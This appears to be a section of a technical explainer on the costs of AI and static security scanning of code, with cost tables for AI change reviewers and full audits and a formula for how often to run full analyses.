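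Suppose a full scan takes an hour, overlay analysis achieves the full tenfold speed-up, and a project scans and merges 1,000 pull requests in a month:

| Practice | Hours scanning pull requests | Hours scanning the main branch | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan of each pull request and after each merge | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Overlay analysis, with a new saved database after each merge | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
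| Overlay analysis, with a new saved database each day | 100 | 30 | 130 |

Developers would wait six minutes for results instead of an hour. At an assumed $0.50 per machine-hour, the middle option, which includes a full analysis after every merge, would cost $550 a month. The daily option would cost $65, though GitHub warns that an older database makes pull-request scans slower and less accurate.

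Overlay analysis needs a normal full CodeQL scan the first time and after a CodeQL upgrade. It also doesn't support projects in which CodeQL has to observe the build.

Running a static analyser more often adds little checking, provided that it hides the findings developers have already dismissed.

### The price of an AI change review

AI reviewers charge for the text they read and write, so each run has a noticeable price. Yang and colleagues estimated the average cost of reviewing one change in SecPRBench:

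| Reviewer | Cost per change | Minutes per change | Cost of 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 luna | $0.02 | 2.7 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.44 | 1.4 | $440 |
| GPT-6 sol | $0.60 | 3.3 | $600 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | $0.74 | 2.7 | $740 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.83 | 5.5 | $830 |
| Grok 4.6 | $3.20 | 12.6 | $3,200 |
| MiniMax M3 | $3.33 | 11.5 | $3,330 |
| GPT-5.6 sol in Codex Security | $3.74 | 7.3 | $3,740 |
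| GLM 5.3 | $4.99 | 20.8 | $4,990 |

Anthropic's Defending Code harness cost a median of $3.65 per change, about ten times the $0.35 median when the same model reviewed the same changes directly.

Reviews that cost more did not reliably find more flaws. Opus 5.5 found about as many as GLM 5.3 for less than a tenth of the cost, while MiniMax M3 cost more than $3 and found the fewest. Price per token can also be a poor guide to the cost of a review. Sonnet 5 cost almost twice as much per review as Opus 5.5, partly because it wrote more than four times as much text.

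A project's own bill may differ. The median change in SecPRBench altered 173 lines in four files, and smaller changes may be cheaper to review. But authors often update a pull request after the first review, and reviewing three versions of a pull request costs about three times as much as reviewing one.

### The price of a full AI audit

Prices for full AI audits vary much more, because an "audit" can be anything from one pass over a small application to a long search of an operating system.

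*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scanned 20 web applications of about 480 to 60,000 lines each. Its figures imply that Codex Security cost an average of about $1 per application with GPT-5.6 Luna and $37 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Code with Opus 5 at medium effort cost $79.60 for all 20, or about $4 each. Auditing a whole application that small can cost about as much as one of the more expensive change reviews in SecPRBench, which covered far larger projects.

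Li and colleagues paid an average of $5.38 per project for Codex and $9.67 for Claude Code, but each search covered only one type of flaw. RepoAudit, a specialised system, averaged $172.77 on C and C++ projects and cost $1,247.66 on the most expensive one. With a newer model, its average fell to $85.15.

*Antaeus*, which analyses every function selected for review, cost a few hundred dollars to run on 35 repositories. The paper reports a cost of about $27 per vulnerability found, compared with $58 for an agent that chose where to look. A more expensive system can therefore be better value if it finds enough additional flaws.

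In *Security is the One AI Workload I Won't Token-Optimise*, technology manager velimattiv (2026) gives a detailed account of auditing larger applications. Audits of three applications, with about 513,000 lines in total, cost roughly 189 Australian dollars, with individual estimates ranging from A$38 to A$104. The largest application, with about 200,000 lines, was the cheapest and fastest to audit, so line count alone is not enough to predict the price.

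At the upper end, VentureBeat reports that Anthropic spent about $20,000 on the search that found a serious bug in the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. *Revelio* (2026) reports that running its system and rival agents on all 100 projects in its sample would have been too expensive.

Some companies charge for usage instead of setting a price per scan. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* explains that customers pay for the tokens a scan uses, with no additional platform fee. A project can roughly estimate its costs by running one audit, but agents may use very different numbers of tokens on the same task.

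### A month of 1,000 changes

Reviewing 1,000 changes with Opus 5.5 at $0.44 each costs $440. Adding one full audit gives the following totals, before anyone checks the reports:

| Full audit added | Price of the audit | Total for the month |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $440 |
| Small web application, Opus 5 at medium effort | $4 | $444 |
| Application of about 169,000 lines | At most $104 | At most $544 |
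| Search on the scale of Anthropic's OpenBSD work | $20,000 | $20,440 |

The third audit cost A$104, and $104 is a safe upper limit because an Australian dollar is worth less than a US dollar.

Checking the reports can cost much more. In the earlier example of precision, a change reviewer made about 64 reports on 1,000 changes. The three audits by velimattiv produced 853 findings, or about 284 per application, of which about 49 had a critical or high severity rating. At $25 per report:

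| | Change review | Full audit, critical and high findings only | Full audit, all findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $440 | $104 | $104 |
| Reports to check | 64 | 49 | 284 |
| Checking cost | $1,600 | $1,225 | $7,100 |
| Total | $2,040 | $1,329 | $7,204 |

If the team checks only the critical and high findings, the break-even price of the audit is $2,040 − $1,225 = $815. If it checks every finding, the checking alone would cost more than the change reviews. These figures combine a hypothetical reviewer with one person's audits, but they suggest that people's time can cost far more than the AI model.

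The number of reports per real flaw therefore matters more than small differences in price. Tal and colleagues' results allow a comparison:

| Scanner | Running cost per flaw found | Reports per flaw found | Total cost per flaw, at $25 per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5, medium effort | $0.98 | 1.30 | $33 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | $0.54 | 1.34 | $34 |
| Snyk Code, a static analyser | No charge for a model | 4.78 | $119 |
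| Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.47 | 4.80 | $120 |
| Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol | $21.92 | 7.85 | $218 |

Codex Security with Luna had the lowest running cost per flaw, but its total was more than three times that of Claude Code. The table probably overstates the totals for Codex Security, which often reported the right file but not the exact line that the scoring required. Most of Snyk Code's unmatched reports were for types of flaw that the benchmark didn't cover, and some may have been worth fixing. The test applications contained many deliberate vulnerabilities, so each flaw would probably cost more to find in a well-maintained project. All the researchers work for Snyk, which sells Snyk Code.

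The first month is likely to be the most expensive, since a tool that remembers earlier decisions leaves less to check in later audits.

### How current products combine the methods

Companies that sell these tools generally run the cheaper checks often and the expensive ones rarely. Help Net Security describes four levels at GitHub:

| GitHub check | Trigger | Code it examines | Flaws it may report |
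|---|---|---|---|
| Local security review | A developer's request, before opening a pull request | Changes on the developer's computer | Those in the changes |
| Pull-request checks | Pull request | The change, with CodeQL's model of the code | Those in the pull request |
| Standard AI Scan | A request by someone who can edit the repository | Files and functions it selects on the main branch, within a time limit | Any in the selected code |
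| Deep Scan | A request, for example before a release or an audit | Existing code, more thoroughly than the standard scan | Any it finds |

GitHub added AI findings to pull requests in July 2026. According to GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026), the findings cover languages and frameworks that CodeQL does not support. GitHub charges for the AI scan only when it examines a qualifying pull request.

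Deep Scan, which GitHub is testing with selected customers, uses Microsoft's MDASH system. Pierre Tempel, a product director at GitHub, says the regular checks are enough for most work but a major release or an audit can justify a deeper search. GitHub puts findings from CodeQL, Standard AI Scan and Deep Scan in the same list and hides Standard AI Scan findings that duplicate CodeQL alerts.

AWS advises customers who use its differential scans to run a full review "periodically", but does not specify an interval. GitLab recommends running a static analyser on every commit and an AI reviewer on merge requests, its name for pull requests. A merge request often contains several commits, so the AI reviewer runs less often than the static analyser.

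The technology manager velimattiv plans to review recent changes after each sprint (a short period of planned work) and run a full audit every third or fourth sprint. With two-week sprints, that would be every six to eight weeks. For now, velimattiv runs a full audit every two weeks and is still experimenting with the interval.

### When to start a full analysis

A project can start a full analysis on a fixed date or in response to an event:

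| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Limits how long a missed flaw waits for another check | Ignores how much the code has changed |
| Number of changes | Runs more often when agents produce more code | May not run for months in a quiet project |
| Release | Can find flaws before users receive the new version | Comes too rarely in some projects and too often in others |
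| New analyser | Applies better detection to old code | Can produce many reports at once |
| Changed trust boundary | Checks assumptions that may have stopped being true | Someone has to notice the change |

A regular schedule is the easiest trigger to set up for a full analysis. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes an option to schedule regular scans.

Scheduling audits by number of changes makes their cost easier to compare with that of change review. If a $104 audit runs every 250 changes, it adds about $0.42 per change, almost as much as reviewing each change with Opus 5.5. At 1,000 changes a month, the audit would run about once a week. If agents doubled the number of changes, it would run twice as often and the cost per change would stay the same.

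Running a full analysis at each release suits software that is hard to update after users install it, such as a phone app. It is less useful for a website whose developers release new code several times a day.

A trust boundary is where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. In the earlier staff page example, the boundary changed without a commit, so the administrator would have had to request an analysis. If the change affects only one part of the system, a project can save money by scanning only that part. Anthropic's product, for example, can limit a scan to one directory.

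A gap in change review is another reason to run a full analysis. OpenAI pauses paid Codex Security scans when a customer's funding runs out. If a team keeps merging code during the pause, it should review those changes afterwards or run a full scan.

### How long a missed flaw remains

If a project runs a full analysis every *T* days, the next analysis comes an average of *T* ÷ 2 days after a flaw that change review misses, because the flaw is equally likely to enter the code at any point between two analyses. If that analysis finds the flaw, it will have gone undetected for an average of 15 days on a monthly schedule or 3.5 days on a weekly one.

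Real analyses miss flaws. If each one independently has a chance *q* of finding the flaw, an average of (1 − *q*) ÷ *q* analyses fail before one succeeds, and each failure adds *T* days:

```
average wait = T/2 + T × (1 − q)/q
             = T × (1/q − 1/2)
```

| Interval | Average wait if *q* = 100% | Average wait if *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 days | 1.5 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |
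| 30 days | 15 days | 45 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 135 days |

Detection takes longer on average when some flaws are much harder to find than others. In the earlier mix, half the flaws have a 90% chance of detection and half have a 10% chance. A monthly analysis would find the easy flaws after about 18 days on average and the hard ones after about 285, for an overall average of about 152 days. A project with many hard flaws may gain more from a better analyser than from more frequent analysis.

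The same formula gives the average number of missed flaws on the main branch at any time. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 monthly changes contained a vulnerability and the reviewer missed 26% of them, or 5.2 a month. With *q* = 50%, a monthly full analysis leaves an average of 5.2 × 1.5 = 7.8 missed flaws, and a weekly analysis leaves about 1.8.

More frequent analyses cost more, so there is an interval that minimises the total of analysis costs and expected damage. Let *K* be the cost of one full analysis, including checking, *m* the number of flaws that change review misses each day, and *D* the expected damage from each flaw per day:

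```
daily cost    = K/T + m × D × T × (1/q − 1/2)
best interval = √( K ÷ (m × D × (1/q − 1/2)) )
```

Suppose each flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of causing a $100,000 loss, so *D* is $10. With 5.2 missed flaws a month and *q* = 50%, the best interval depends on the cost of the analysis:

| Cost of one full analysis, including checking | Best interval |
|---|---|
| $1 | Less than a day |
| $1,329, as in the worked month | About 23 days |
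| $21,225, for a $20,000 search with 49 reports to check | About 90 days |

Nobody knows the expected damage precisely, but the square root makes the best interval less sensitive to errors in the estimate. If the true damage were four times as high, the best interval would be half as long. The time developers take to fix a reported flaw adds to the damage but does not change the best interval, because analysing more often does not speed up the fix.
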